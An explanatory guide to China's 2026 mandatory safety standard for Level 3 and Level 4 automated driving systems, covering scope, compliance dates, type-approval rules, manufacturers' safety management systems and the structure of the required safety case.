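# China's 2026 safety standard for automated driving: what carmakers, truck makers and robotaxi companies must do before July 2027

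## What the standard is and how it came about

GB 44721-2026 is a Chinese national standard that sets safety requirements for cars, buses and trucks that can drive themselves within set conditions. It is China's first mandatory standard for this kind of automation, known as Level 3 and Level 4. Its English title is "Intelligent and connected vehicle: Safety requirements for automated driving system". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which approves vehicle models for sale, organised the work. Two standards authorities, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, approved the text on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard applies to motor vehicles with at least four wheels that carry passengers (category M) or goods (category N), according to MIIT's statement of 4 August, reprinted in the legal newspaper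 法治日报 as *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It does not cover automated parking systems.

### Levels of automation and other basic terms

China sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Much of the world's car industry uses a broadly similar scale maintained by SAE, an American engineering body.

Level 2 is driver assistance. On a motorway, for example, the car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the lorry ahead, but the driver watches the road throughout and must correct the car if it misreads a lane marking. A separate mandatory standard covers Level 2.

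Level 3 is conditional automation. With the same commuter in slow traffic on an urban expressway, the car now does all the driving, and she does not have to supervise it. But she has to stay in her seat, fit to drive, because the car will prompt her to take over when it reaches roadworks it cannot handle. The standard's term for her role is "fallback user".

At Level 4, or high automation, a vehicle such as a robotaxi can drive with nobody in the driver's seat. If a sensor fails, the vehicle finds somewhere to stop without human help. It can drive itself only in the areas and conditions its maker designed it for. A vehicle with no such limits would be Level 5, which the standard does not cover.

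Level 2 differs from the levels above it in who performs the dynamic driving task, meaning all the moment-to-moment work of watching the road, deciding, steering, braking and signalling. Better steering alone does not raise a system above Level 2. A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which the legislature put out for comment in August 2026, makes the same distinction. According to the summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an annotated list of the country's rules, an automated vehicle performs the entire task in place of the driver, while driver assistance performs part of it.

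The operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and states of the vehicle and its user for which the maker designed the system. Every promise about a Level 3 or Level 4 system holds only within these conditions. Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told 葛 and 肖 (2026), in *自动驾驶首部强标落地*, that carmakers used to advertise "L2+" or "L2++", labels that gave buyers little information. For a Level 3 system, he said, the maker must clearly specify the stretches of road and the weather in which it can be trusted to drive.

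When the system cannot go on and nobody takes over, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The February 2026 draft already required more than braking in lane. According to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems*, a Level 3 car would have to be able to change lanes and park clear of traffic if, say, its driver had a stroke. Sun Hang, chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute and one of the drafters, told the Xinhua news agency that the approved text aims for a Level 3 vehicle to stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic, and for a Level 4 vehicle to reach a safe area out of the way of traffic, which Sun called the higher requirement (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). The difference makes sense, since a Level 4 vehicle may have no driver on board to move it afterwards.

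Type approval is the government permission a manufacturer needs to make and sell a vehicle model. 刘 (2026), in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批*, reported that under the June 2026 draft, whether two vehicles are of the same type depends partly on their driving software, sensors, operating conditions and strategy for minimal risk manoeuvres.

### Recommended and mandatory standards

Chinese national standards carry one of two main prefixes. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which the state encourages companies to adopt. GB alone marks a mandatory standard. Under the Standardization Law, nobody may produce, sell or import a car or any other product that fails to comply with a mandatory standard.

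*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* points out that, in practice, a recommended standard can acquire legal weight when a permit, regulation or contract relies on it. That happened to this standard's predecessor, GB/T 44721-2024. 葛 and 肖 report that local authorities used it as a technical reference for road tests of Level 3 cars, as did the officials who handled the first Level 3 approvals. The new standard's tests also follow three recommended standards, for track, road and simulation testing, so a company that wants its Level 3 car approved can't easily ignore them.

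### The voluntary standard and the gap it left

In September 2022, the national committee for automobile standards asked for comments on a draft of the predecessor, GB/T 44721-2024. According to SESEC, a European project that follows standards-making in China, the committee gave as its reason that the safety of automated vehicles was uneven and the industry urgently needed common specifications. The final version appeared on 29 September 2024 and took effect the same day.

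Many of the companies that would have to comply with such rules helped write them. *GB/T 44721-2024 智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统通用技术要求* (天天值得买, 2026) lists Huawei, Baidu, SAIC, Changan, Xpeng, Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Bosch among the drafting bodies, along with a road-safety research centre of the Ministry of Public Security. It also lists Sun Hang as an individual drafter, so there is some continuity of people as well as of text.

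The 2024 standard already covered a broad range of subjects. Its scope, as translated in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), includes overall requirements, the dynamic driving task, what happens when the system can no longer perform that task, and human-machine interaction. The standard's weakness was that manufacturers could ignore it unless a permit required them to follow it.

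The second weakness of the 2024 text seems to be that it asked companies for much of the right material but gave nobody else a way to check it. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), published in June 2026, lists 18 revisions made in the new standard. They change the existing provisions on company safety assurance and on the safety case, the structured file in which a manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough, and add procedures for inspecting both. They also add criteria for deciding when two vehicles are of the same type, and a chapter on how the standard comes into force.

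### Why MIIT acted

MIIT's statement in 法治日报 explains the decision mainly by the need for standards to keep up with the industry. The technology was improving quickly, road trials were spreading, and two Level 3 models received conditional permits in 2025. The ministry says the new standard gives automated vehicles a single safety baseline for entry to the market and puts responsibility for safety more firmly on the companies. In June, when the text was nearly finished, 新华网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) focused on feasibility, citing a solid industrial base, maturing technology and reasonable expectations about costs and benefits.

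Sun Hang told Tang that the standard should end the hyping of concepts in marketing and give consumers more confidence.

The ministry's published case for the standard rests on market access and industrial development. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* places the February draft in the context of a series of crashes, some of them fatal and some involving robotaxis. The August statement mentions none of these crashes. They may well have influenced the ministry, but that is an inference from the timing.

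### From draft to final text

MIIT had the national automobile standards committee start work on the mandatory version in 2025. The ministry published a first draft for comment on 12 February 2026, along with four other draft standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on safety requirements*. Comments closed on 13 April.

The approval draft, the version a ministry considers finished and submits for signature, came out on 16 June. The public could comment from 17 to 24 June, a short period for a text of this kind, though the main consultation had already run for two months. That same month, the United Nations approved a global regulation on automated driving systems that China had helped lead the work of drafting. The Chinese standard was approved on 30 July and announced on 4 August.

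The text itself became public later. On 31 August, 金融界's *我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标正式文件发布，2027年7月1日实施* (2026) reported that the official document was on the national standards platform, and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the news in English the next day.

So for most of August, journalists were describing a standard they could not yet quote. 葛 and 肖, writing on the day of the announcement, say their account of the safety case comes from the February consultation draft. IGARR's *China* (2026), a regulatory bulletin of 26 March, was less careful. It said China had "published a new GB standard" when the consultation still had more than two weeks to run.

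It is only partly clear how much the standard changed during drafting. The title stayed the same from February to the final version, as the entry in SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* shows, and so did the vehicle categories, the two levels of automation and the starting date of 1 July 2027. The outline of the final text in 金融界 also matches what was known of the June draft, including the chapters on monitoring the Level 3 driver and on remote assistance for Level 4.

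The 18 revisions that LexisNexis listed are almost certainly changes from the 2024 standard, not changes the ministry made after the consultation. One is a change of title that had already happened by February, and others add the inspection of the safety case and the same-type criteria, both of which IGARR had described in March. MIIT's August announcement does not list any late changes. Wording and thresholds could have changed between June and July without much notice, so a figure that appears only in coverage of the drafts is unconfirmed until checked against the official text.

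### The four parts of the standard

MIIT groups the standard's content under four headings, the first of which covers the manufacturer. A manufacturer must be able to manage safety through design, production and the years after a vehicle goes into service. The ministry divides this work into four parts: safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. (Gu Shunyao, a vice-president of the driving-software company Momenta, told 葛 and 肖 there were seven, because he counted the three stages of the product's life separately.) The manufacturer must also run its own simulation, track and road tests during development, and have the facilities to do so.

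The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and it must not expose its users or anyone else on the road to unreasonable risk. MIIT's statement attaches no crash rate to that benchmark. More specific rules govern how the system must behave in various traffic situations, and when and how it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to 刘, the June draft added that a Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance, meaning advice from staff elsewhere, to drive.

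The standard tries to prevent misuse through rules on how the system interacts with users. Switching the system on and off must be safe, and the vehicle must show clearly whether the system is ready, active or has handed back control. A Level 3 vehicle must also monitor whether the person in the driver's seat is still able to take over. The manufacturer must tell buyers what level of automation they have bought, what the system can and cannot do, and when their role changes. Besides the owner's manual, it may use channels such as its website and the vehicle's screen.

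Inspection has three parts. Inspectors examine the company's safety arrangements and check whether its safety case is complete and robust. A third-party testing body then tests the system on a track, on public roads and in simulation to check whether it can do what the company claims in the safety case.

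## Which vehicles must comply, and by what date

Whether and when a vehicle must comply depends on the kind of vehicle, its level of automation and the date its manufacturer applies for type approval.

### Vehicles and systems in scope

The goods vehicles in scope include light, medium and heavy trucks, according to *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle*, a notice from USITO, a trade association of American technology companies in China. MIIT's scope does not distinguish between private and commercial use, so the same rules apply to a family car with a Level 3 motorway function and a driverless coal lorry.

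The standard does not seem to cover the small driverless carts that deliver parcels, sell snacks or patrol business parks. Yantai and Shenzhen's Longgang district, among others, have their own rules for what they call "functional driverless vehicles". The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would have central government departments write national measures for these vehicles, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The standard does apply to a driverless light truck, even one carrying the same parcels, because it is a goods vehicle.

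Some cars will offer Level 3 on motorways and Level 2 in town. Their makers should expect to meet both this standard and the Level 2 standard, GB 47955-2026.

The standard excludes automated parking itself, but can cover how parking interacts with the driving system. 殷 and 龚 (2026), in *告别单一里程竞赛*, report that under the June approval draft a manufacturer must address parking in its safety case if the parking function shares controls or displays with the driving system, or if the car can switch between the two. The manufacturer must then explain why the controls and the switching are sound. For example, if a car drives itself to a car park and offers on the same screen to park, the standard would cover the switch to parking but not the parking manoeuvre. MIIT has also proposed a separate mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 parking systems, starting on 1 January 2028.

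A permit to test on public roads is different from type approval. In July 2026 the Xiangjie G9 received a Beijing permit for Level 3 tests at 120 km/h. 殷 and 龚 explain that the permit lets the carmaker test the car under set conditions but not sell it as an approved Level 3 model. The dates below depend on type approval, which is how MIIT will enforce the standard, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. These dates alone do not determine whether or when robotaxis that run on test permits must comply.

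### Who has to comply

The duties in MIIT's statement fall on the vehicle manufacturer, not on the driving software developer or the fleet operator.

That division matters because many carmakers buy their driving software from suppliers. Momenta alone held 65% of the Chinese market for third-party city driver assistance between March 2025 and February 2026, according to an industry report cited by 刘. If several carmakers install the same supplier's Level 3 system, each must show that its own vehicle complies, with its own sensors, brakes and displays. Carmakers would do well to specify in the supply contract which test data and design documents the supplier must hand over, and how soon after a software change it must do so.

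Fleet companies are in a similar position. Pony.ai, which runs robotaxis and driverless trucks, used to fit its system to finished heavy trucks. It now develops the trucks jointly with vehicle makers, one of its vice-presidents told 殷 and 龚. The truck maker would presumably be responsible for such a vehicle under the standard, even though Pony.ai built the driving system.

The ban on non-compliant vehicles also covers imports, so the standard applies to cars that foreign manufacturers build abroad and ship to China. SESEC advises European companies to work out where the standard differs from international requirements and how much adapting will cost.

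### The two compliance dates

Models newly submitted for type approval must comply from 1 July 2027. Models that already have type approval must comply from "the 13th month" counted from that date. *自动驾驶新国标公示* (张, 2026) takes this wording from the June draft.

Reports differ on what the 13th month means. 张 describes the transition as one year long, so it runs from July 2027 to June 2028 and approved models must comply from 1 July 2028. Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a 13-month transition and a deadline of 1 August 2028. The July date fits the Chinese wording better, since the duty starts in the 13th month, not after it.

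Both dates come from the June draft. TechNode's report on the final text confirms the general start date of 1 July 2027, but not how long approved models have to comply. That period should be in chapter 11, on implementation, if the final version keeps the chapter order that IGARR listed in March. Until a company has checked that clause in the official text, it should plan for 1 July 2028, because being ready a month early is a small burden compared with a month in which it cannot legally build or sell the car.

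Chinese authorities can change compliance dates even after a standard takes effect. The mandatory standards on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, but four weeks later the authorities amended both to apply to vehicle types newly submitted for approval from 1 July 2026. Nothing published so far suggests a similar delay for the automated driving standard, and a company would be unwise to plan on one.

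### When a changed vehicle becomes a new type

Type approval covers a type of vehicle, not each car that leaves the factory. A manufacturer therefore needs to know how much it can change an approved model before the changed version counts as a new type and needs its own approval. Under the June draft, the elements to compare include:

- the driving software, for instance a new program for planning the vehicle's path
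- the perception system, for instance cameras in place of a laser sensor
- the automated driving functions, for instance lane changes in a system that used to stay in its lane
- the operating conditions, for instance use at night, in rain or at a higher speed
- the strategy for minimal risk manoeuvres, for instance stopping on the hard shoulder instead of in the lane.

The examples are only illustrations. 刘 and Internet Info Agency name the elements but don't say how large a change has to be.

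The missing threshold matters most for software. A carmaker may send out over-the-air updates every few weeks. If every software change created a new type, the company would need a new approval even to correct a fault in how the car reads lane markings. The rule is probably not that strict, but carmakers will need to find out which changes create a new type before they plan their updates for 2027.

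A manufacturer may have to reassess its safety evidence even when an update does not create a new type. Software upgrades, changed parts and new risks that emerge in use may all require this, according to 殷 and 龚. GB 44496 also requires the manufacturer to have a system for managing updates safely. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, by the law firm CMS, describes a February 2025 joint notice from MIIT and the market regulator on approvals, recalls and over-the-air upgrades for vehicles with driver assistance. The notice is relevant to the Level 2 functions of many of the same cars.

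An update that turned a Level 2 car into a Level 3 car would clearly bring the car under the standard for the first time, because it would add an automated driving function.

### Three worked cases

If a carmaker applies in July 2027 for type approval of a new Level 3 saloon, the car must meet the whole standard from the start, including the inspection of the safety case and the third-party tests.

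If the company applies in June, the deadline is less certain. The reported wording covers models that newly apply from 1 July and models that already have approval. A model whose June application is still under review on 1 July fits neither category. The natural reading is that the filing date determines the deadline, which would give the car until July 2028, but the carmaker should check with MIIT before relying on this. Filing early would gain the company about a year, but it would then have to bring a car already in production up to the standard, which may well be harder than designing the car to meet it.

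The second case is a Level 3 model that received type approval in 2026. Its maker can keep building it unchanged until the transition ends, probably on 1 July 2028, and every car built from then on has to comply. The two models that received conditional permits in December 2025 probably belong in this group too, but their permits have their own terms, including limits on roads and top speed.

These older models may need technical changes to comply. The June draft sets minimum abilities, which for Level 3 include changing lanes and crossing junctions other than roundabouts, according to 张. 殷 and 龚 add that the minimum varies with the level of automation and the road conditions. A system that can only follow the car ahead in slow traffic might need new software or sensors. Those changes could make the car a new type, which its maker would have to submit for approval again without the benefit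 of the transition.

The reported wording does not address cars built before the deadline but still unsold after it. The Standardization Law bars the sale of non-compliant products as well as their production, so manufacturers may be unable to sell any of these cars that do not meet the standard. The wording also does not mention cars that customers already own.

In the third case, the system in that 2026 model works at up to 80 km/h, and in October 2027 the carmaker wants to release an update that raises the limit to 120 km/h. Speed is one of the operating conditions, so the faster version probably counts as a new type, and the carmaker would need approval before releasing the update. Because the carmaker would be applying after 1 July 2027, the faster version would have to comply immediately. The transition would cover only the 80 km/h version.

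If the carmaker instead applied for the faster version in, say, March 2027 and received approval by June, that version would already be an approved model when the standard took effect and would have the same 2028 deadline as the slower one. If the October update only corrected a fault and did not change the speed, roads or functions, the carmaker would have a much better argument that the type had not changed.

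### Other mandatory standards with nearby dates

A Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle must also meet other mandatory standards, several of which are new or about to change. The dates in the table come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

| Standard | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GB 44497-2024 | Recording of automated driving data, including data on crashes and other events | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
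| GB 44495-2024 | Cybersecurity, including external connections, communications and data | New type-approval applications since 1 July 2026 |
| GB 44496-2024 | Software updates, including over-the-air updates | New type-approval applications since 1 July 2026 |
| GB 7258-2026 | General safety of motor vehicles on the road | 1 July 2027 |
| GB 1589-2026 | Vehicle dimensions, axle loads and masses | 1 July 2027 |
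| GB 48319-2026 and GB 48320-2026 | Security of the location and mapping data that vehicles collect | 1 October 2027 |
| Draft revision of GB 4785-2019 | External lights, including identification lamps for automated driving | Proposed for 1 January 2028 |
| Draft standard on automated parking | Safety of Level 3 and Level 4 parking systems | Proposed for 1 January 2028 |
| Draft standard on vehicle data security | How manufacturers protect and process vehicle data | Proposed for 1 July 2028 |

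The carmaker in the first case should already be working to the requirements in the top three rows, whether it files in June or July. If it files in July, GB 7258-2026 and GB 1589-2026 could also apply, because they take effect on the same day as the automated driving standard. Each may have its own transition rules, which the carmaker should check. GB 1589-2026 matters to anyone who mounts sensors on the outside of a vehicle, because its revised limits allow for radars, cameras and antennas. A mandatory test of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules is also in draft.

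An October 2026 draft proposes the identification lamps and is open for public comment until 19 December. The lamps would show a blue-green light while the automated driving system is active and go out when the system is switched off, with no manual switch. They would be optional. Only vehicles whose Level 3 or higher system meets GB 44721 could have them, so a model still relying on the transition might not be allowed them until it complies.

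## Setting up the manufacturer's safety management system

Before inspectors judge a vehicle, they check whether its manufacturer has a safety management system, meaning the company-wide rules, roles and records it uses to find and control safety risks over a product's life. Tests on a finished vehicle can't replace this system, because they cover a limited number of situations and the manufacturer may change the software many times afterwards.

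MIIT's announcement lists the parts of the system but gives little detail on what would satisfy an inspector. The United Nations regulation of June 2026 is a useful guide because, according to MIIT's account in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the Chinese standard covers all its core technical requirements. In January, China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rule built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UN guidance is not binding, even in countries that apply the regulation.

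A 2023 guide from four Chinese ministries, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, is more specific about staff and paperwork. It set requirements for companies that wanted to join a trial for approving automated vehicles and using them on the road. Meeting many of those requirements would be sensible preparation for the new standard.

### The four company-wide parts

The safety policy sets out the company's goals and who is responsible for meeting them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the UN guidance an inspector checks that the policy states principles and objectives, recognises the risks of automated driving and describes how the company governs safety. The inspector also looks for evidence of commitment and for ways of involving staff. A carmaker could show a policy signed by its chief executive, a chart naming the person who can stop a software release, and minutes of a meeting where that person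 stopped one.

Risk management means finding hazards, judging how serious and how likely they are, and deciding what to do about them. Some hazards come from faults, such as a camera that fails, while others arise when everything works as designed, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. The 2023 guide required a full-time team for each kind, as well as teams for security and software updates. An inspector would expect a register of hazards listing an owner, a decision and a date for each. In November 2026 the national automobile standards committee also published draft guidance on assessing and governing the risks of AI in vehicles. It would be non-binding, with comments open until 10 December.

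Safety assurance means checking that the precautions work. (English accounts also use the term for the whole management system.) If the register lists a cabin camera as the way to detect a sleeping driver, somebody has to measure how often it does. The records would include internal audits, test results and figures from cars in use, along with proof that somebody followed up any bad results.

The fourth part is 安全提升, which can mean either safety improvement or safety promotion. The UN guidance covers both meanings, with material on continuous improvement and on people, skills and safety culture. A proposed revision focuses on the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety. So a company should be able to explain why the engineer who accepts a risk is competent to do so, and show what it changed after its last serious mistake.

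### Development, production and the years in service

Momenta's vice-president counted three further headings, which apply the same work to the stages of a vehicle's life. They date back at least to the February draft, according to *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) by the American law firm Sidley, which worked from a machine translation.

The 2023 guide required a dedicated organisation in charge of design, which a group of companies could share. Its staff had to include specialists to define the system's functions, design its architecture and safety, write software, run simulations, integrate the system and test the whole vehicle. The company also needed a written development workflow showing each department's tasks and each step's inputs, outputs and reviewers. That workflow would now have to include the development tests that the standard requires.

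In production, the aim is for every car to match the design the authorities approved. A camera mounted two degrees off its angle could make a well-tested system misjudge distances. The factory would therefore need to calibrate each car's sensors, keep the results, and record the parts and software version in the car when it leaves.

The company has to keep monitoring its vehicles after sale. It needs staff to receive reports from owners, dealers, police and the cars, and a procedure for deciding which reports need urgent action. 葛 and 肖 report that the required system covers over-the-air updates and accident handling as well as research and production.

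### Following one fault through the system

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h on a motorway at dusk approaches a stationary maintenance truck. The car brakes late and stops less than two metres from the truck. Nobody is hurt, but the owner complains through the carmaker's app. The fault, the figures and the carmaker's response below are invented to show what each part of the safety management system has to do.

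The carmaker first needs to save the data. An ordinary event data recorder captures crashes, so it may have no record of a near miss. GB 44497 requires a separate recorder for automated driving, which stores data on how the system was operating. The carmaker should copy this data before the car overwrites it and note the car's software version.

The case then goes to triage, where an engineer confirms that the system was active and within its operating conditions, searches for similar complaints and finds two. She passes the case to the safety team the same day. If she had found nothing wrong, she would still have had to write down why. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 proposal to amend the UN guidance says manufacturers systematically analyse every occurrence after deployment, although not every analysis leads to corrective action.

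The risk assessment shows why a near miss can be as serious as a crash. The software misclassified the truck's lit arrow board as an overhead sign until the car was 60 metres away. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car at 80 km/h needs about 58 metres to stop. At 100 km/h, which the system also allows, it needs about 88 metres and would hit the truck at roughly 60 km/h. The safety team rates the risk as unacceptable and limits the system to 70 km/h after dark until it has a fix.

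The software supplier then retrains the part of the system that recognises objects. The retrained system may brake for real overhead signs, causing the driver behind to run into the car, so validation has to cover this error as well as the original one. The team replays the original recordings, varies the light, speed and type of truck in simulation, and repeats the main cases on a track and on the road. The team also needs to check the simulator against real braking results. UN News (2026) reported that the UN rules require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria.

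Before releasing the fix, the carmaker checks whether it creates a new vehicle type, and updates the safety case. Someone who did not write the fix should approve it. The update might go to 500 cars first and to the rest a week later. The carmaker has to know which cars have installed it, since a car parked in a basement garage for a month may still have the faulty version. Cars without the update should keep the lower speed limit.

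The team keeps monitoring the cars after the last one has the update. It counts how often they brake late or needlessly per 100,000 kilometres of automated driving and compares both rates with those from before the change. It also adds the truck with the arrow board to its permanent tests so that a later update does not bring the fault back.

The carmaker should report to the authorities without waiting for all this to finish. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the UN guidance provides safety performance indicators and templates for short-term and periodic reports. China's national procedure is less settled. *首部自动驾驶强制性国标* (王, 2026) reports that MIIT is still working on a supporting standard for exchanging and managing data on safety incidents. Until that standard appears, a carmaker should agree with MIIT on what to report and how quickly, and ask the market regulator whether the fault is a defect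 that requires a recall.

Other duties depend on where the car is and what permit it has. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, for example, require companies to suspend activity immediately and report after certain serious crashes. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require manufacturers to cooperate with police investigations of crashes that happen while the system is driving, and would let the authorities order them to suspend a risky system or recall the cars.

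### Controlling suppliers

In the late-braking case, a carmaker that could not see inside its supplier's software would know that the car braked late but not why. The 2023 guide expected the manufacturer to understand the technology in its product, including the boundaries and interfaces between the systems that perceive the road, make decisions and control the car. The company also had to keep a database of who made each of those systems and how they performed.

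葛 and 肖 list supply-chain risk among the subjects the new management system must cover. A carmaker that buys its driving software will probably need at least one team that can question the supplier's safety analysis, reproduce its main tests and reject a release. The contract should give that team the right to audit the supplier and to get incident data within days.

It should also cover faults found elsewhere. If a supplier sells the same software to five carmakers and one of them discovers the arrow-board problem, the other four need to hear about it before their customers do. Suppliers may resist because they owe the first carmaker confidentiality, but they can describe a fault without naming the car. Small changes matter too, because new firmware in a radar can alter what the driving software receives even if that software hasn't changed.

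Suppliers can have their own systems audited. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation for the safety management system of Mobileye, which develops driving technology, after assessing it against EU rules for Level 4 vehicles. AutoTechInsight's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* describes this as an independent assessment of how the company governs safety. An audit like this could save a carmaker some work, but it isn't evidence that the carmaker installed the sensors correctly or answers its own customers' complaints. Nothing published so far indicates that Chinese inspectors would accept a European audit in place of their own.

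### The audit and later reviews

MIIT's announcement gives the tests of the driving system to third-party bodies but does not say who will inspect the company.

An inspector can learn a lot by tracing one hazard through the company's files. If the hazard is a sleeping driver, she might check who identified it, what precaution the company chose, which test showed that the precaution worked, and whether any owner has since reported a failure. She could then ask the engineer named in the file to explain the decision. Companies that write their procedures a month before the audit will struggle with this because they will have very few records of anyone using them.

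It is hard to predict how strict the inspectors will be. Sidley found that the February draft relied heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" without defining them, which may leave the approving authorities considerable discretion. Some discretion is unavoidable in rules about management, since a maker of 2,000 driverless trucks a year does not need the same organisation as a maker of two million cars. Companies would still benefit from asking early what evidence the inspectors want.

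After approval, regulators may periodically check that a company is following its own system, according to 葛 and 肖, who do not say how often. Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, told 王 that carmakers will have to monitor their cars in real time and bear lifelong responsibility for safety. MIIT's announcement mentions neither real-time monitoring nor a lifelong duty.

### Typical failures and the 2026 enforcement action

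Some carmakers have released over-the-air updates without enough validation, according to Internet Info Agency. This often shows in the version numbers, for example when the test report covers version 4.2 but the cars are running 4.3. Sometimes the report is dated after the release. The agency also describes accident data that investigators could not trace properly and confusion over who was responsible when a Level 3 system handed back control.

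Carmakers tend to discover that logs are missing after a crash, when it is too late to recover them. The car may have overwritten the crucial seconds, or the supplier may have deleted its copy after 30 days. Missing logs can hurt the carmaker in court as well as in an audit. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court said that courts may order manufacturers and others who control the data to hand over true and complete records if they are needed to establish the cause of a crash.

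The authorities are already looking for such failures. On 27 August 2026 MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment and the market regulator began a one-year national campaign on vehicle quality and on whether cars leaving the factory match the approved design. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists several questions that bear directly on the safety management system:

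- Has the company adequately tested and validated its driver-assistance and automated driving functions?
- Do the car and the company's cloud platform have adequate protection for data security, cybersecurity and AI safety?
- Has the company considered foreseeable misuse and extreme use of innovative designs?
- Does its marketing match what the product can do?
- Has it kept complete logs for investigating incidents?

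The campaign should run until late August 2027, nearly two months after the new standard takes effect. The campaign also covers Level 2 functions, so a carmaker with no Level 3 model could face the same questions now.

On 10 October the same four agencies published a draft notice that would strengthen the rules on testing during development and on safety assessments of innovative designs. It expressly covers the validation of software functions and applies to vehicles with automated driving. Comments closed on 10 November. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* is a list prepared with the help of AI models and tells readers to rely on the official documents, so companies should read the draft itself before changing their test plans. In the late-braking case, the carmaker would want the simulation results, track tests and signed release decision already on file, whatever the final notice requires.

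## Writing the safety case

In the safety case, the manufacturer uses audits, test reports and incident records from its safety management system to argue that a particular driving system is safe enough. Carmakers must submit it to regulators before they launch a new model, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. 葛 and 肖 describe the safety case as the standard's core innovation and its biggest difference from the Level 2 standard.

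Companies used to compete on how far their cars had driven. Zhang Xiang, a visiting professor at Huanghe Science and Technology University, says in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Chi, 2026) that they will now compete over "who has more complete safety cases". Li Jun of Tsinghua told 王 that passing three main tests used to be enough to qualify, but carmakers now have to supply a complete safety argument.

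### Claims, arguments and evidence

刘 reports that the June draft requires the file to be structured as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians on crossings at night". The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument explains why that evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable. Without an argument, the inspector has to work out what the test reports prove.

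*自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* (潘, 2026) describes a safety case that starts with the claim that the system poses no uncontrolled safety risk. Under that claim, the company argues separately about faults, hazards that arise without any fault, and cyberattacks. Each branch must end in measured data that others could reproduce. If a test later fails, the company can trace which claims depended on it.

A Momenta representative told Pan that the safety case has to argue systematically that the system meets the technical requirements in Annexes A, B and C. Under the recommended standard, companies supplied something closer to an evaluation report. Momenta has to organise its evidence for this argument from early in development because it cannot easily fill gaps later.

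Pony.ai's representative told the same reporter that the industry has plenty of road data but lacks a systematic method for turning it into an argument. Both companies would benefit if smaller rivals found the file hard to write, but Pony.ai is right to distinguish between having data and having an argument.

ISO, the international standards body, offers guidance in ISO/TS 5083. The document covers how to achieve and demonstrate the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, trucks and buses, from design through to the period after deployment, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*. An ISO draft of the document includes a clause on the safety case. A company new to the subject could use ISO/TS 5083 to plan its file, then check the file against the Chinese annex.

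### What the annex requires

The annex on the safety case runs to 17 pages. It was Annex D in the June draft, according to *开车可以不系安全带了？* (差评, 2026), a commentary on a self-publishing platform. The main list of its contents so far comes from 葛 and 肖, who took it from the February draft, so companies should check each item against the final text.

The manufacturer has to describe the system's functions, including its configuration, how it operates and the conditions for switching it on and off. For a Level 3 motorway system, the entry might state that the system works only on mapped motorways, at up to 80 km/h, with the driver belted in, and not in heavy rain. Under the June draft, a Level 3 safety case also specifies when the system goes straight to a minimal risk manoeuvre without asking the driver to take over, which might include a sudden loss of the main computer.

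Another part describes the system's layout, including its hardware and software components, what each does, and how the driving system relates to the rest of the vehicle. If the front camera and the backup radar share a fuse, for instance, a good diagram would show that one blown fuse would disable both. 差评 reports that the company must have a fallback for failures but can choose which one. If a laser sensor fails, a second laser sensor or radar and cameras could take over.

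The company then lists the risks it has identified, summarises its hazard analysis, and explains how it has reduced, mitigated or accepted each risk. For example, it might reduce the risk from low sun by checking the camera against radar, and mitigate a burst tyre by having the car slow gently and stop on the hard shoulder. It may have to accept the risk of a deer jumping out five metres ahead of a car at 80 km/h, because no braking system could stop the car in time. An inspector should be concerned if a file contains no accepted risks, because the company probably didn't search for risks thoroughly enough.

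Finally, the file needs criteria for verification and targets for validation. In ordinary engineering use, a criterion decides whether the system passes a given test, for example by stopping at least one metre short of a pedestrian. A target sets the result that the testing as a whole must achieve, such as no more than one needless hard braking in 10,000 kilometres. The company should set both before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to choose a target the car has already met.

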